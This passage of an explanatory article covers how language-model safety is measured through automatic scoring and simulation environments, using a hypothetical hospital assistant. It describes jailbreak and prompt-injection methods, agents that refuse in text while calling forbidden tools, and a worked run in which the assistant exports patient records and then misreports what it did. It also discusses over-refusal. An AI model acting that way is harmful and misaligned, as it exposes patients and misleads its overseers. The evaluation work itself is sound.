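# Automatic metrics and simulation environments for measuring the safety of language models

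## The two methods and what each one measures

A large language model is a computer program that learns patterns from large amounts of text and produces text in reply to a request. Companies now connect these models to email, databases and other software, so a model's output can trigger actions as well as answer questions. Safety testing checks whether a model will do harm, for instance by giving dangerous instructions, leaking private data or obeying an attacker. Researchers mainly either send the model a set of prompts and use software to score the recorded answers, or place it in a simulated environment with tools, users and consequences and watch what it does.

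These methods are usually called "automatic metrics" and "simulation environments", a slightly unfortunate pairing because the names refer to different parts of a test.

### Drawing out behaviour and scoring it

Every safety test involves eliciting behaviour from a model and then judging it. Testers can send one fixed prompt or set up an interaction in which each new message depends on what the model has just done. The scorer that judges the behaviour may be a rule (such as a search for the words "I cannot"), a classifier (a model trained to sort text into categories such as toxic and harmless), an LLM judge (a language model instructed to grade another model's output or behaviour) or a person.

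Official guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which joins nine countries and the European Union, makes the same division. Its *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) separates the "generation of outputs" from the "evaluation of outputs". It advises that scoring should stay the same for every model in a comparison, while prompts and settings may change with the purpose of the test. The document deals mostly with tests of capability, but the distinction also applies to tests of safety.

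An automatic metric scores a model's recorded outputs with a number computed by a rule, a classifier or another model, with no human judging each case. A simulation environment draws out behaviour by having the model act over several steps in an artificial setting that responds to its actions. A test can combine the two, and most simulations do. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) codes 40 benchmarks (standard sets of test cases) by the realism of the environment and by scoring method, and 28 of them score by rules. *The Scales of Justitia* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) sorts evaluation methods by whether software or people do the evaluating, so a one-line question and a long simulated task can fall in the same group.

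Existing tests cover all eight combinations of the two parts, though some fit less neatly than others. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) cite a study by Zou and colleagues as an example of scoring by rule. In that study of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's refusals, software searched each answer for set phrases. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) built a test of replies to adolescents in distress and used an LLM judge to label the replies. Some of the test's items are single prompts and others run over several turns. Agent-SafetyBench's scorer works as a classifier because its makers trained it for that one job, though Li and colleagues list it under LLM judges.

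People rarely score simulated runs. Li and colleagues list only one benchmark under "human rubrics", AgentHarm, and although people wrote its rubrics, LLM judges apply them. ARIA 0.1, a pilot evaluation by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025), is a better example of people scoring interactions. Its annotators judged both replies to a written list of prompts and conversations with live testers.

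| Scorer | One fixed prompt | Interaction |
|---|---|---|
| Rule | Zou and colleagues' jailbreak test: a search for set phrases in the answer | AgentDojo: checks on simulated email, banking and travel software |
| Classifier | RealToxicityPrompts: a toxicity score for the model's continuation of a sentence | Agent-SafetyBench: a purpose-trained model labels each run |
| LLM judge | The adolescent mental-health test of Yu and colleagues (single-prompt items) | ToolEmu: a language model imitates the tools and an LLM judge grades the run |
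| Person | ARIA 0.1, model testing: annotators judge replies to a written list of prompts | ARIA 0.1, red teaming: annotators judge conversations in which live testers attack the system |

ARIA also gives a small demonstration that changing how behaviour is elicited can change a score even when the scoring method stays the same. Annotators answered one risk question for every kind of test, with higher scores meaning more risk. On that question, a meal-planning application scored 9.00 out of 10 on the written prompts and 3.15 when live testers attacked it. An application for discussing television series without spoilers scored 2.00 on the written prompts and 3.19 under attack. There were only eight written prompts for the meal planner and three for the television application, so the sizes of these gaps mean little.

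Researchers who compare automatic metrics with simulation are usually comparing automatically scored single responses with simulated interaction. A single-response test sends the model a fixed prompt and scores its answer. This is still the most common kind of test, and 68 per cent of the 210 safety benchmarks that Yu and colleagues reviewed rely on isolated single-turn exchanges. Anthropic's engineering guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes single-turn tests as the main method for earlier language models and notes that multi-turn tests have become more common as capabilities have grown.

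### The hospital assistant

Suppose a hospital's language-model assistant can search the clinical database and export documents. A user with no right to the data asks it to export the identifiable records of every patient in a drug trial. The assistant may refuse in its reply, or it may comply there, for example by explaining how to pull the records. It may also call the export tool, regardless of what it tells the user.

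A tool call is a structured instruction that a language model sends to software to make it do something, such as query a database or send an email. An agent is a language model that can call tools and act over several steps. A trajectory is the full record of one run, with its messages, tool calls and the environment's replies.

A single-response test of this assistant would send the request, usually with no tools attached, and check the answer for a refusal. In a simulation, testers would also give the assistant an imitation database and an imitation export tool, and let it act until the run ends. They could score the final message, use a state check, or both. A state check inspects the environment during or after the run to see whether a forbidden action took place.

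The two methods can give different verdicts on the same run. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) tested agents with mock tools in six regulated fields, including pharmaceuticals. It scored every run twice, once by searching the final message for refusal phrases and once by applying a fixed check to the tool calls the model attempted. In one run, a model answered a pharmaceutical request with "I understand your request but I must follow data protection protocols", but it also called a clinical-data query tool and a document-export tool with forbidden parameters. The phrase search scored this run as safe, while the tool-call check scored it as unsafe. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) reports the same pattern in open-weight models, where the refusal comes after the model has already made the call.

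A scorer that reads only the text can also count a leak that never happened. For example, a hospital assistant might write that it has exported the records when it has made no tool call. Anthropic's guide gives a similar example of a booking agent that ends with "Your flight has been booked", where the real outcome is whether the database holds a reservation.

A single-response test measures what a model writes in response to a request, while a simulation measures what a whole system does. An agent's behaviour depends on both the model and the software that passes it inputs, runs the tools and returns the results. Anthropic says that agent tests in general evaluate the model and this software together.

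Li and colleagues give several reasons to expect a model's actions to have different consequences from its answers, and most of them apply to the hospital. Staff can filter out a bad paragraph before anyone reads it, but they cannot recall a file once the assistant has sent it outside the hospital. Harm can build up over a chain of tool calls that each look harmless. The agent's actions change its environment, which then affects its next step. An agent also reads material from many sources as it works, so an attacker could hide an instruction in a patient's notes without ever speaking to the assistant.

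The better method depends on the harm being measured. If the concern is that a model will write instructions for making a poison, the text itself is the harmful product, and a single-response test examines it directly. In the patient records example, the export of the records matters more than the text the model writes.

### What a score has to get right

The most common summary of a safety test is the attack success rate, the share of harmful or adversarial test cases in which the model did the unsafe thing. If testers put 100 versions of the records request to the assistant and the scorer marks 12 of the runs unsafe, the rate is 12 per cent. The rate is easy to calculate but harder to interpret. In the formal account by Chouldechova and colleagues, a judge, J, gives each response a 1 or a 0. J stands in for s, the verdict that an ideal application of the success criteria would give, and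 the test prompts stand in for D, the distribution of harmful requests that the tester cares about. Testers want to know the probability that the model's response to a request from D is unsafe according to s. The attack success rate estimates that probability, and the estimate can be wrong because J misjudges responses, because the prompts don't represent D, or because "unsafe" was poorly defined at the start.

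Two properties of a score matter here, and people often confuse them. The first, reliability, is the degree to which repeating the measurement gives the same result. Language models vary from run to run, so one run per test case can mislead. A hospital presumably cares how an assistant behaves over many occasions, and one that withholds the records three times out of four will withhold them on three successive occasions only 42 per cent of the time (0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75).

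Construct validity is the degree to which a score measures the property it is said to measure. The idea comes from psychology, where researchers measure things they cannot observe directly, such as intelligence. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) traces the idea to a 1955 paper by Cronbach and Meehl. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of 445 language-model benchmarks, argues that "safety" and "robustness" are abstract in the same way and need the same care.

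*EvalSafetyGap* (2026) points out that a score can be reliable without being valid. Suppose the hospital assistant always apologises and always exports the file. A search for refusal phrases would give it a perfect safety score on every repetition. That score accurately measures whether the assistant apologises, but it is worthless for judging whether patient records stay in the hospital. Chouldechova and colleagues note that a tester could define an unsafe response as one that contains the word "hibiscus", which is perfectly precise but has nothing to do with safety.

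*EvalSafetyGap* also divides validity into several kinds of evidence. Content validity concerns coverage, such as whether the test requests include the ways people really try to get at patient records. Convergent evidence is agreement with other measures of the same property, and discriminant evidence is the lack of a strong link with measures of something else. Predictive and ecological validity concern whether scores support claims about behaviour in actual use. A single-response test of the hospital assistant might have good coverage, since a thousand phrasings are easy to run, but predict behaviour in actual use poorly.

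The International Network warns that testers who choose automatic scoring tend to measure whatever machines can score easily rather than what they set out to measure. It recommends checking automatic scores against human judgements on a representative sample. Yu and colleagues did this for their mental-health test, and their LLM judge exactly matched expert judgements on 77 per cent of 30 sampled items.

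### Three claims that a result may support

How good a measurement has to be depends on what someone wants to conclude from it. Chouldechova and colleagues distinguish between descriptive claims, which summarise what happened in a test, inferential claims, which generalise beyond it, and evaluative claims, which judge a quality such as safety. For safety tests, it helps to separate three statements that people base on a score.

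A logged export call is enough to establish the claim "this model failed here", provided that the scorer read the log correctly. The claim doesn't require a representative sample or a theory of safety. Either method can support it, and developers can examine the trajectory and try to fix the cause. A test that finds no failure provides much less information than one that does.

**"Model A is safer than model B."** To support this claim, the two numbers must estimate the same quantity. Chouldechova and colleagues compare the problem to a medical trial that measures two-year survival for one treatment and three-year survival for the other, a mismatch that no sample size would fix. Similar mismatches arise in safety testing when one team gives an attacker a single attempt per request and another counts the best of many. An assistant that exports the records in 5 per cent of independent attempts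 has about a 92 per cent chance of doing so at least once in fifty attempts, so one paper could report it as nearly safe and another as nearly defenceless.

A comparison between models, however, can tolerate some unrealism. If a scorer misses a tenth of each model's failures, their ranking stays the same. The ranking can be wrong when the error differs between models, for instance because one of them phrases its refusals in a way that the rule does not recognise. Chance can also affect the ranking, and researchers often ignore it. *EvalSafetyGap* cites the finding of Bean and colleagues that only 16 per cent of the benchmarks they reviewed used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

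The claim **"This model is safe enough to deploy"** is the most demanding, because it concerns behaviour that nobody has yet observed, in conditions that the testers do not control. Supporting it requires a failure rate under realistic conditions, an estimate of how often the dangerous situation will arise, a view of how bad each failure would be, and a decision about how much harm is acceptable. Yu and colleagues propose correcting for frequency by multiplying the share of harmful requests that a model does not refuse by the share of real traffic that such requests make up. For Claude 3 Haiku, they combined refusal rates of 97.8 per cent on self-harm and 95.1 per cent on hateful content with estimates of how often each topic appears in real conversations. Although the refusal rates were similar, the results were roughly 1 unrefused request per 100,000 queries for self-harm and 7 for hateful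 content.

Even if the hospital's testers run 300 simulated requests and see no export, the true rate could still be as high as 1 per cent at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. With 2,000 such requests a year, that would mean up to 20 leaks. The calculation also assumes that the simulated requests resemble the real ones, which is uncertain.

Yu and colleagues conclude that current safety benchmarks are an inadequate basis for claims about safety in deployment. NIST takes a milder view in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a notice of draft guidance covering both language models and agents. It says that automated benchmarks cannot meet every evaluation objective but suit organisations short of time, expertise or money. For agents in regulated, high-stakes settings, *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) recommends testing tool calls as well as text. The hospital assistant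 is such an agent. Whether a simulated hospital would reveal what the assistant does in a real one depends on the simulation's fidelity, meaning how closely it matches the conditions of real use.

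## How an automatic safety score is computed from a single response

A single-response test is faster and cheaper to run than a simulation but lacks most of its realism. Testers choose a set of prompts, collect the model's answers, run a scorer over them and combine the results into a rate. Choices at each step can change the final number, sometimes by more than the difference between two models' scores.

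### From prompts to a rate

The prompts determine what a safety test measures, and poor ones can make a sensible model look dangerous. Chouldechova and colleagues examined 160 "harmful" prompts from Chu and colleagues' jailbreak study and found that many of them asked for nothing harmful. One asked how the paid subscription model of adult websites works. Of the ten prompts about political activities, only one clearly asked for something that OpenAI's policy forbids. Prompts can also be too easy to refuse. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) put 50 forbidden requests to 22 models inside a well-known role-play jailbreak. Eleven of the models refused every request, so the test could not distinguish between them until the team averaged the results over three jailbreaks.

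Testers then have to decide how many answers to sample, since a model's answers vary from run to run, by an amount that depends on a setting called temperature. In a one-shot test, they take one answer per prompt, while in a best-of-many test they count the attack as a success if any of several answers is unsafe. Chouldechova and colleagues discuss a paper in which Huang and colleagues reported a success rate of 89 per cent for their own jailbreak, based on the best of 392 answers to each prompt, and 31 per cent for a rival method, based on a single answer.

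Chouldechova and colleagues tested how much resampling can do by itself by sending Chu and colleagues' prompts to Llama 2 7B Chat without any jailbreak. With 50 answers per prompt at a high temperature, at least one answer counted as unsafe for 83 per cent of the prompts. The best of the 17 jailbreaks that Chu and colleagues tested had reached 88 per cent on the same model. The two teams used different judges, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that some sophisticated attacks achieve little more than sending the original prompt many times.

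For n prompts with one answer each, the attack success rate is the average of the scorer's verdicts J (1 for unsafe, 0 for safe):

attack success rate = (J₁ + J₂ + … + Jₙ) / n

Testers must decide whether to count unusable answers in the total, n. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) reports GPT-4o's grades for one model's answers to harmful prompts in ten languages. In Swahili, GPT-4o graded 88 answers safe, 129 unsafe and 94 invalid. The attack success rate is 41 per cent if testers keep the invalid answers in the total and 59 per cent if they drop them.

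### Refusal phrases and trained classifiers

The simplest scorer checks only whether a response contains a set refusal phrase, such as "I cannot". It marks the response safe if it finds one and unsafe otherwise. Suppose the hospital assistant replies to the unauthorised user, "I cannot confirm your role, but this query will return every participant's name and date of birth." The scorer finds "I cannot" and marks the answer safe, even though it gives the user the query. If the assistant instead replies, "Only the trial's data manager can request identifiable records", the scorer finds no set phrase and marks a good refusal unsafe.

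Recent reliability studies mostly examine classifiers and LLM judges, so less is known about how well phrase matching agrees with human labels. There is some evidence that it makes more errors on some models than on others. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a finding by Andriushchenko and colleagues that both a rule-based judge and a GPT-4 judge often scored Claude 2.1's distinctive safe behavior as harmful, a mistake that was rare for other models.

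Early trained classifiers looked for toxic language. Liu and colleagues describe research showing that these classifiers relied too much on mentions of minority groups, so they flagged harmless sentences and missed subtle hate speech. Newer classifiers, such as Llama Guard, sort a model's answers into safe and unsafe. The harmful answer to the patient-records request looks ordinary because it consists of database commands for extracting trial records, so a classifier that learned mainly from violent or abusive text may well mark it safe.

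*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) attacked four open-weight models using 100 harmful requests and five methods, then compared 6,642 human labels with the verdicts of four safety judges from the literature, including Llama Guard 3 and the HarmBench benchmark's classifier. On a subset balanced between harmful and harmless answers, the judges' average accuracy was only slightly above the 50 per cent expected from random guessing. The HarmBench classifier was right 45 per cent of the time on Llama 3.1 8B's answers to plain requests and 58 per cent of the time on those of a larger Gemma model.

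For these figures, the team first ran another automatic judge, StrongREJECT, on all the answers, and people labelled only those it flagged as harmful. This left out the many plain refusals that any scorer would get right, so the test measures performance on difficult cases and cannot show how many harmful answers StrongREJECT missed. The paper's label figures are also inconsistent, because it gives 1,437 harmful answers as 78 per cent of the total when they would be 22 per cent. The result is a warning about tests under attack and does not give the error rate of classifiers in general.

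Attacks that make many attempts are especially likely to benefit from a scorer's mistakes. Best-of-N, for example, sends up to 10,000 slightly altered copies of a request. If a scorer wrongly flags one in a thousand harmless answers as harmful, 10,000 harmless answers would produce about ten apparent successes, and testers usually need only one to count the attack as successful. In one comparison in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Best-of-N had the highest success rate of the attacks before correction for false alarms and the lowest afterwards.

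Switching to a newer classifier may not make the score reliable. *MultiBreak* (2026), a benchmark of multi-turn jailbreaks, found that Llama Guard marked many harmless answers as unsafe. Two newer safety judges gave attack success rates about 30 per cent apart for the same two models.

### LLM judges and answer keys

An LLM judge receives the prompt, the answer and a rubric, the written instructions on what counts as unsafe. The rubric makes it more flexible than a classifier, since a hospital, for example, could add its own access rules without training anything. The judge can still score an answer on its topic instead of its substance. If the hospital assistant declines the export, explains that trial records can reveal diagnoses and home addresses, and suggests asking for anonymised data, a judge may mark this helpful refusal unsafe because it discusses sensitive records at length.

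*SARSteer* (2025), a study of models that accept audio, found this pattern. People labelled 500 answers without seeing the LLM judge's verdicts, and their labels matched the judge's on 90.8 per cent of them. The judge labelled only three unsafe answers as safe, but it labelled 43 safe answers as unsafe. In all 43, the model had clearly refused and then added harmless material, such as an explanation of the danger or a legitimate alternative.

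Raw agreement can be misleading, because two scorers who both say "safe" nearly all the time will agree often by chance. Researchers therefore report Cohen's kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. In *SARSteer*, chance alone would give 51 per cent agreement, so an agreement of 90.8 per cent gives a kappa of 0.81. Other recent checks found similar values. *Omni-SafetyBench* (2025) compared the majority vote of five LLM judges with the majority vote of three people on 500 cases and found a kappa of 0.78 on whether an answer was harmful. The kappa among the people themselves was 0.84, so part of the disagreement probably comes from cases that are hard for anyone. *IndicSafeEval* (2026) used 100 answers per language and found kappas of 0.84 for Hindi and Bengali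 and 0.81 for Marathi.

These results may be so much better than those in *A Coin Flip for Safety* because both the scorers and the answers differ. Samples with many clear refusals are easier to judge than answers that another judge has already flagged. A judge's kappa in one study therefore doesn't establish its reliability in a different test. Adding more judges doesn't guarantee accuracy either, since *A Coin Flip for Safety* found requests on which its four judges were almost unanimous but still disagreed with the human labels.

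A judge's reliability also depends on the subject of the response. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) had six LLM judges assess responses using a rubric of six yes/no questions. Some responses concerned overt harms such as violence, and others concerned automated decisions and advice in regulated fields such as finance, which is closer to the hospital's situation. The judges gave broadly similar verdicts on violence, but on regulated advice only Claude Haiku 4.5 marked most of the responses unsafe, on the grounds that a language model should not give such advice at all.

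The team also translated the same answers into five languages and checked whether each judge's verdicts stayed the same. One judge, Command A, gave matching verdicts 98.67 per cent of the time on whether an answer about regulated matters was safe, but its Krippendorff's alpha, another measure that allows for chance, was only 0.09. Nearly all its verdicts were the same, so the high agreement is weak evidence that it could recognise an unsafe answer. Alpha can also be misleadingly low when one verdict dominates, so Vishnubhotla and colleagues report both figures. They compared the judges with one another but not with people, so their study measures how consistent the verdicts were without testing whether they were correct.

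The fourth scorer is an answer key. Testers write questions with fixed options, and software compares the model's choice with the stored answer. Because the correct answers are set in advance, the software makes no separate judgement that would need checking against people's. Errors come from mistakes in the key or answers the software cannot read. Wang and colleagues excluded one model from such a test because 21 per cent of its output was unreadable.

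The larger problem with an answer key is that it doesn't test whether a model would act on the answer it picks. A question might describe the unauthorised request for patient records and ask whether an assistant should comply or refuse. A model that picks "refuse" gets full marks for identifying the right policy, but it might still write the database query when a user asks for it.

### Precision, recall and F1

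The 500 answers in *SARSteer* show how researchers summarise a scorer's errors. "Positive" here means unsafe, as it usually does in safety testing.

| | Judge: unsafe | Judge: safe |
|---|---|---|
| People: unsafe | 183 true positives (TP) | 3 false negatives (FN) |
| People: safe | 43 false positives (FP) | 271 true negatives (TN) |

The usual measures follow from these four counts:

- Precision is the share of flagged answers that are really unsafe: TP / (TP + FP) = 183/226 = 0.81.
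- Recall, or sensitivity, is the share of unsafe answers that the scorer flags: TP / (TP + FN) = 183/186 = 0.98.
- Specificity is the share of safe answers that the scorer leaves alone: TN / (TN + FP) = 271/314 = 0.86.
- F1 combines precision and recall: 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 0.89.
- Balanced accuracy is the average of recall and specificity: (0.98 + 0.86) / 2 = 0.92.

The judge labelled 45.2 per cent of these answers unsafe, compared with 37.2 per cent for the human labellers. It therefore overstated the unsafe share by eight percentage points, despite its respectable F1.

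Wang and colleagues demonstrated a more serious weakness of F1 on R-Judge. In this benchmark, the model under test reads records of what agents did and judges whether each one is safe or unsafe. An answer key supplies the correct verdicts. R-Judge contains 571 records, of which 52.7 per cent are unsafe, and its headline score is F1.

Now imagine a program that answers "unsafe" every time without looking at the record. It catches every unsafe record, so its recall is 1. Its precision equals the share of records that are unsafe, which we can call p. Putting these values into the formula gives:

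F1 = 2 × p × 1 / (p + 1) = 2p / (1 + p)

With p = 0.527, the result is 1.054/1.527 = 0.690. Five of the 21 models for which Wang and colleagues had valid results scored below this, with F1 values between 0.30 and 0.57. Yet all five could tell safe from unsafe records to some extent, which is impossible when every record gets the same answer.

F1 does not count true negatives, so a model gets no direct credit for recognising that a safe record is safe. o3-mini correctly cleared 97 per cent of the safe records, the best result in the group, but it missed so many unsafe ones that its F1 was 0.702, barely above the score for always giving the same answer. Llama 3.1 8B cleared only 4 per cent of the safe records. Its F1, calculated from its published recall and specificity, is also about 0.70, so the two models look equally good on that measure.

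On balanced accuracy, the constant answer scores only 0.5, because its recall is 1 and its specificity is 0, while Llama 3.1 8B scores 0.52 and o3-mini 0.76. The F1 of a constant answer also depends on the mix of records. If 90 per cent of them were unsafe, always answering "unsafe" would earn an F1 of 0.95. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend publishing all four counts and not relying on F1 alone where true negatives matter.

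### Correcting a rate for the scorer's mistakes

If testers know how often a scorer errs, they can correct the rate it produces. The method comes from medicine, where Rogan and Gladen proposed it in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) sets out the same derivation for LLM judges. The answers that a scorer flags include the unsafe ones it catches and the safe ones it flags by mistake:

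observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose the hospital's scorer marks 12 per cent of answers unsafe, with a sensitivity of 0.85 and a specificity of 0.95. (These numbers are invented.) The true unsafe rate is then (0.12 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.85 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.07/0.80, or 8.75 per cent. Out of 1,000 answers, about 87 or 88 are unsafe, and the scorer catches about 74 of them. It also flags about 46 of the roughly 912 safe answers, for a total of 120 flags. More than a third of the flags are false alarms, even though the scorer correctly classifies 95 per cent of safe answers, because safe answers far outnumber unsafe ones.

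*A Coin Flip for Safety* uses a simpler correction, multiplying the observed rate by the scorer's precision. In the hospital example, this gives about 7.4 per cent. The correction removes the false alarms but does not account for the unsafe answers that the scorer missed.

With the hospital's scorer, the observed rate is too high when the true rate is below 25 per cent and too low when it is above. A scorer like this makes very safe models look less safe than they are and very unsafe models look safer, so it understates the difference between them.

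In practice, testers have to estimate sensitivity and specificity from a calibration set, which is a sample of answers that people have also labelled. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, provide a confidence interval that includes the uncertainty from this step. If the hospital has 1,000 scored answers and a calibration set of 100 unsafe and 100 safe ones, their formula gives an interval of about 2 to 14 per cent for the true rate. The usual interval around the uncorrected rate would be about 10 to 14 per cent, which excludes the corrected estimate. Most of the added uncertainty comes from specificity, so the hospital would do better to spend more of its labelling budget on safe answers. Lee and colleagues suggest a small pilot to decide how to divide the labels between safe and unsafe answers.

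The correction is unreliable when the scorer is weak. Sensitivity and specificity then add up to little more than 1, so the formula divides by a number close to zero, and small errors in the estimates become large errors in the result. The formula can also return an impossible rate. If the hospital's scorer had flagged only 4 per cent of answers, the corrected rate would be negative, and testers would have to report it as zero.

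The problem is harder when the scorer's error rates differ between models. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two models each produce unsafe answers half the time and a judge is right about 80 per cent of each model's answers. The judge catches 76 per cent of the first model's unsafe answers and wrongly flags 16 per cent of its safe ones. For the second model, the figures are 90 and 30 per cent. The measured unsafe rates are therefore 46 and 60 per cent, which makes the first model look considerably safer even though both are equally unsafe. Testers who report only the judge's overall accuracy would miss this difference in error rates.

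Lee and colleagues prove that the correction still works if the calibration set and the test contain different proportions of good and bad answers, provided that the judge's errors depend only on whether an answer is good or bad. Researchers could then calibrate a judge once and use it for every model, which would save a lot of labelling. Fiedler (2026) tested whether this condition reliably holds in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*.

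Fiedler asked LLM judges to grade the answers of two models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge with known answers. In biology, Gemma was actually ahead by 4.8 percentage points, but one judge, Mistral Large, put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with the same error rates put Gemma 33 points behind, with a confidence interval that excluded the true gap. This happened because the judge graded Gemma's answers much less accurately than Qwen's, and the correction amplified the difference. Using separate error rates for each model removed the false confidence but made the interval too wide to be useful.

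Another method, PPI++, was more accurate. It starts from the average of the human labels for each model and uses the judge's verdicts only to adjust that average, giving them less weight when the judge is poor. It correctly put Gemma ahead in biology but made the lead about three times too large. Fiedler's study shows that such reversals can happen with real models, but it measured correctness rather than safety and covered too few models and judges to establish how often they happen. Anyone using one judge to compare several models should label some answers from each model and publish the judge's error rates for each. If those rates are high or clearly differ between models, it is sensible to make a weaker claim.

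### Over-refusal and severity

An accurate attack success rate can still be misleading. A hospital assistant that refuses every request would have a rate of zero but be useless to the staff. Over-refusal means refusing harmless or legitimate requests, such as when the trial's own data manager asks for the records. A test made up entirely of harmful prompts cannot detect it. If some of the supposedly harmful prompts are innocent, as Chouldechova and colleagues found, over-refusal improves the model's score.

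Testers can measure over-refusal by adding legitimate requests and reporting the share that the model refuses. Wang and colleagues cite two benchmarks, XSTest and OR-Bench, that do this for single prompts. For the hospital, testers might pair each improper request with a proper one that differs only in who is asking. An assistant that refuses everything would then get half the cases wrong. The false alarms in *SARSteer* suggest a related risk. If a judge penalises refusals that explain or suggest an alternative, developers who optimise for its score will tend to produce curt models.

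Pass/fail scoring doesn't record how severe a failure is. An answer that reveals one patient's initials and an answer that reveals the diagnoses of everyone in a clinical trial each count as one failure. Yu and colleagues found that 166 of the 210 safety benchmarks they reviewed (79 per cent) use pass/fail rates as their main or only measure. Only 36 distinguish between levels of harm, and only 14 of those include a principled reason for the levels used.

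However, LLM judges agree with people less on how severe a response is than on whether it is unsafe. In *IndicSafeEval*, the LLM judge's agreement with people on Hindi answers fell from a kappa of 0.84 for safe/unsafe labels to 0.70 for graded scores. A reasonable compromise is to publish the pass/fail rate with a breakdown by severity, and to have people check the most serious cases.

### What stored answers allow, and what they leave out

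Single-response tests remain popular because they are inexpensive and easy to repeat. Evaluators can run them at a scale that would be difficult for most simulations, and with enough prompts they can estimate fairly small failure rates. Repeating a test is easy because every model gets the same prompts and the same scorer. Companies sometimes change or withdraw the models they host, which can make it impossible to collect the same answers again, but stored answers can still be analyzed. Wang and colleagues released their logs so that others can reproduce the analysis without querying any models.

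Stored answers are easy to score again when a better scorer becomes available or someone doubts the first one. For the ten-language test mentioned earlier, the research team had a second judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, grade about 3,150 answers that GPT-4o had already graded. The number of answers marked unsafe changed by only about 2 per cent of the total. Similar totals can hide disagreements about individual answers, so a re-scoring should compare the verdicts case by case. It also helps to store every answer, because a team that keeps only the worst of 392 answers to each prompt can't work out what a test with one answer per prompt would have shown.

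A score can reflect only what the response contains. In a test without tools, the hospital assistant cannot export anything, so its answer shows at most what it would be willing to write, and a refusal in text does not always carry over to tool calls. The score also misses side effects, such as a copy of the records left in a shared folder, and the rest of the conversation. A user who received a polite refusal might reply that he is the trial's new data manager and ask again, but the test ends before that second request.

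## How a simulation environment produces a safety result

A simulation responds to what the model does, so its result depends on both the model and how testers built the environment. Even a small detail, such as what a simulated colleague recommends, can change the result a great deal.

### The parts of an environment

Every environment has a starting state, which is everything in the artificial world before the model acts: files, database records, accounts, permissions and waiting messages. Tools let the model read or change that state, and a task sets its goal. Many environments also contain simulated users or colleagues, whose messages come from another language model or a script. Safety tests usually add pressure toward an unsafe action, such as a deadline or an instruction an attacker has hidden in a document. A stopping rule ends the run, and a scorer produces the safety result.

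Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *BeSafe-Bench*, a benchmark for agents that operate websites, phones and robots, describe the loop formally. At step t, the environment is in state sₜ and the agent receives an observation oₜ, which usually shows only part of that state. The agent chooses an action aₜ using its instruction, the current observation and the record of what it has already seen and done. A transition function T, which is simply the way the environment works, then produces the next state:

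sₜ₊₁ = T(sₜ, aₜ)

The new state produces a new observation, and the loop repeats. Because each observation depends on earlier actions, one early choice can make two runs of the same test diverge. For example, a hospital assistant that opens the access list at the start will see that the user has no right to the records, but one that skips this check may never get that information.

A mistake in the starting state can change what a result means. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, built a simulated company network called Zero Energy and told models to gain administrative control of part of it. Help Net Security reported in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run, but a misconfigured router had let them reach internal systems without breaking in from outside. The result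 is evidence of what the models can do inside such a network, but much weaker evidence of whether they could have broken in. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that AISI plans to test both starting positions, inside and outside the network, in the next version.

Zero Energy tests capability, since the models were doing what AISI had told them to do, but the same kind of error could spoil a safety test. If the hospital's testers accidentally put the user on the access list, the assistant would be right to export the records, but the scorer would count the export as a failure.

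The point at which a run stops also affects the result. *Workerville* (Luo, Mao and colleagues, 2026), a simulated workplace for agents, ends each run after five steps, so an agent that would give in at the eighth step passes. *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (Jiang and Tang, 2026) lengthened a travel-planning test to more than 50 steps, whereas such tests typically have 10 to 20. The agents then broke more of the constraints on the trip, even though nobody was urging them to.

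### One run of the hospital assistant

Suppose the hospital's testers build a mock clinical system containing 240 invented patients. The assistant can query the database, look up permissions and approvals, and export files. Only the trial's data manager may see identifiable records. The testers instruct a second language model to play a junior researcher who wants these records, and to mention a deadline if the assistant refuses. After five steps the run ends, and a state check looks for any file outside the protected folder that contains names or dates of birth.

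| Step | What the assistant does | What the environment returns |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Looks up the researcher on the access list | No permission to see identifiable records |
| 2 | Declines the export and offers anonymised totals | The researcher replies that the report is due in an hour and that the data manager has approved the request |
| 3 | Searches the log of approvals | No approval on file |
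| 4 | Exports all 240 records, with names, to a shared folder | Confirmation that the file exists |
| 5 | Tells the researcher that it can share only anonymised totals | The run ends |

The state check finds the file and returns "unsafe". A single-response test would probably have ended with the refusal at step 2 and marked the assistant safe. The trajectory also shows that the assistant looked for an approval, found none, and exported the records anyway, so the failure was not caused by the lack of a way to check the researcher's claim. A developer who saw only the final verdict might have wasted time adding an approvals tool.

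### Levels of fidelity

In the lowest-fidelity environments, such as ToolEmu, a language model imitates the tools, so testers can add a tool just by describing it. However, the imitation may behave in ways the real software would not.

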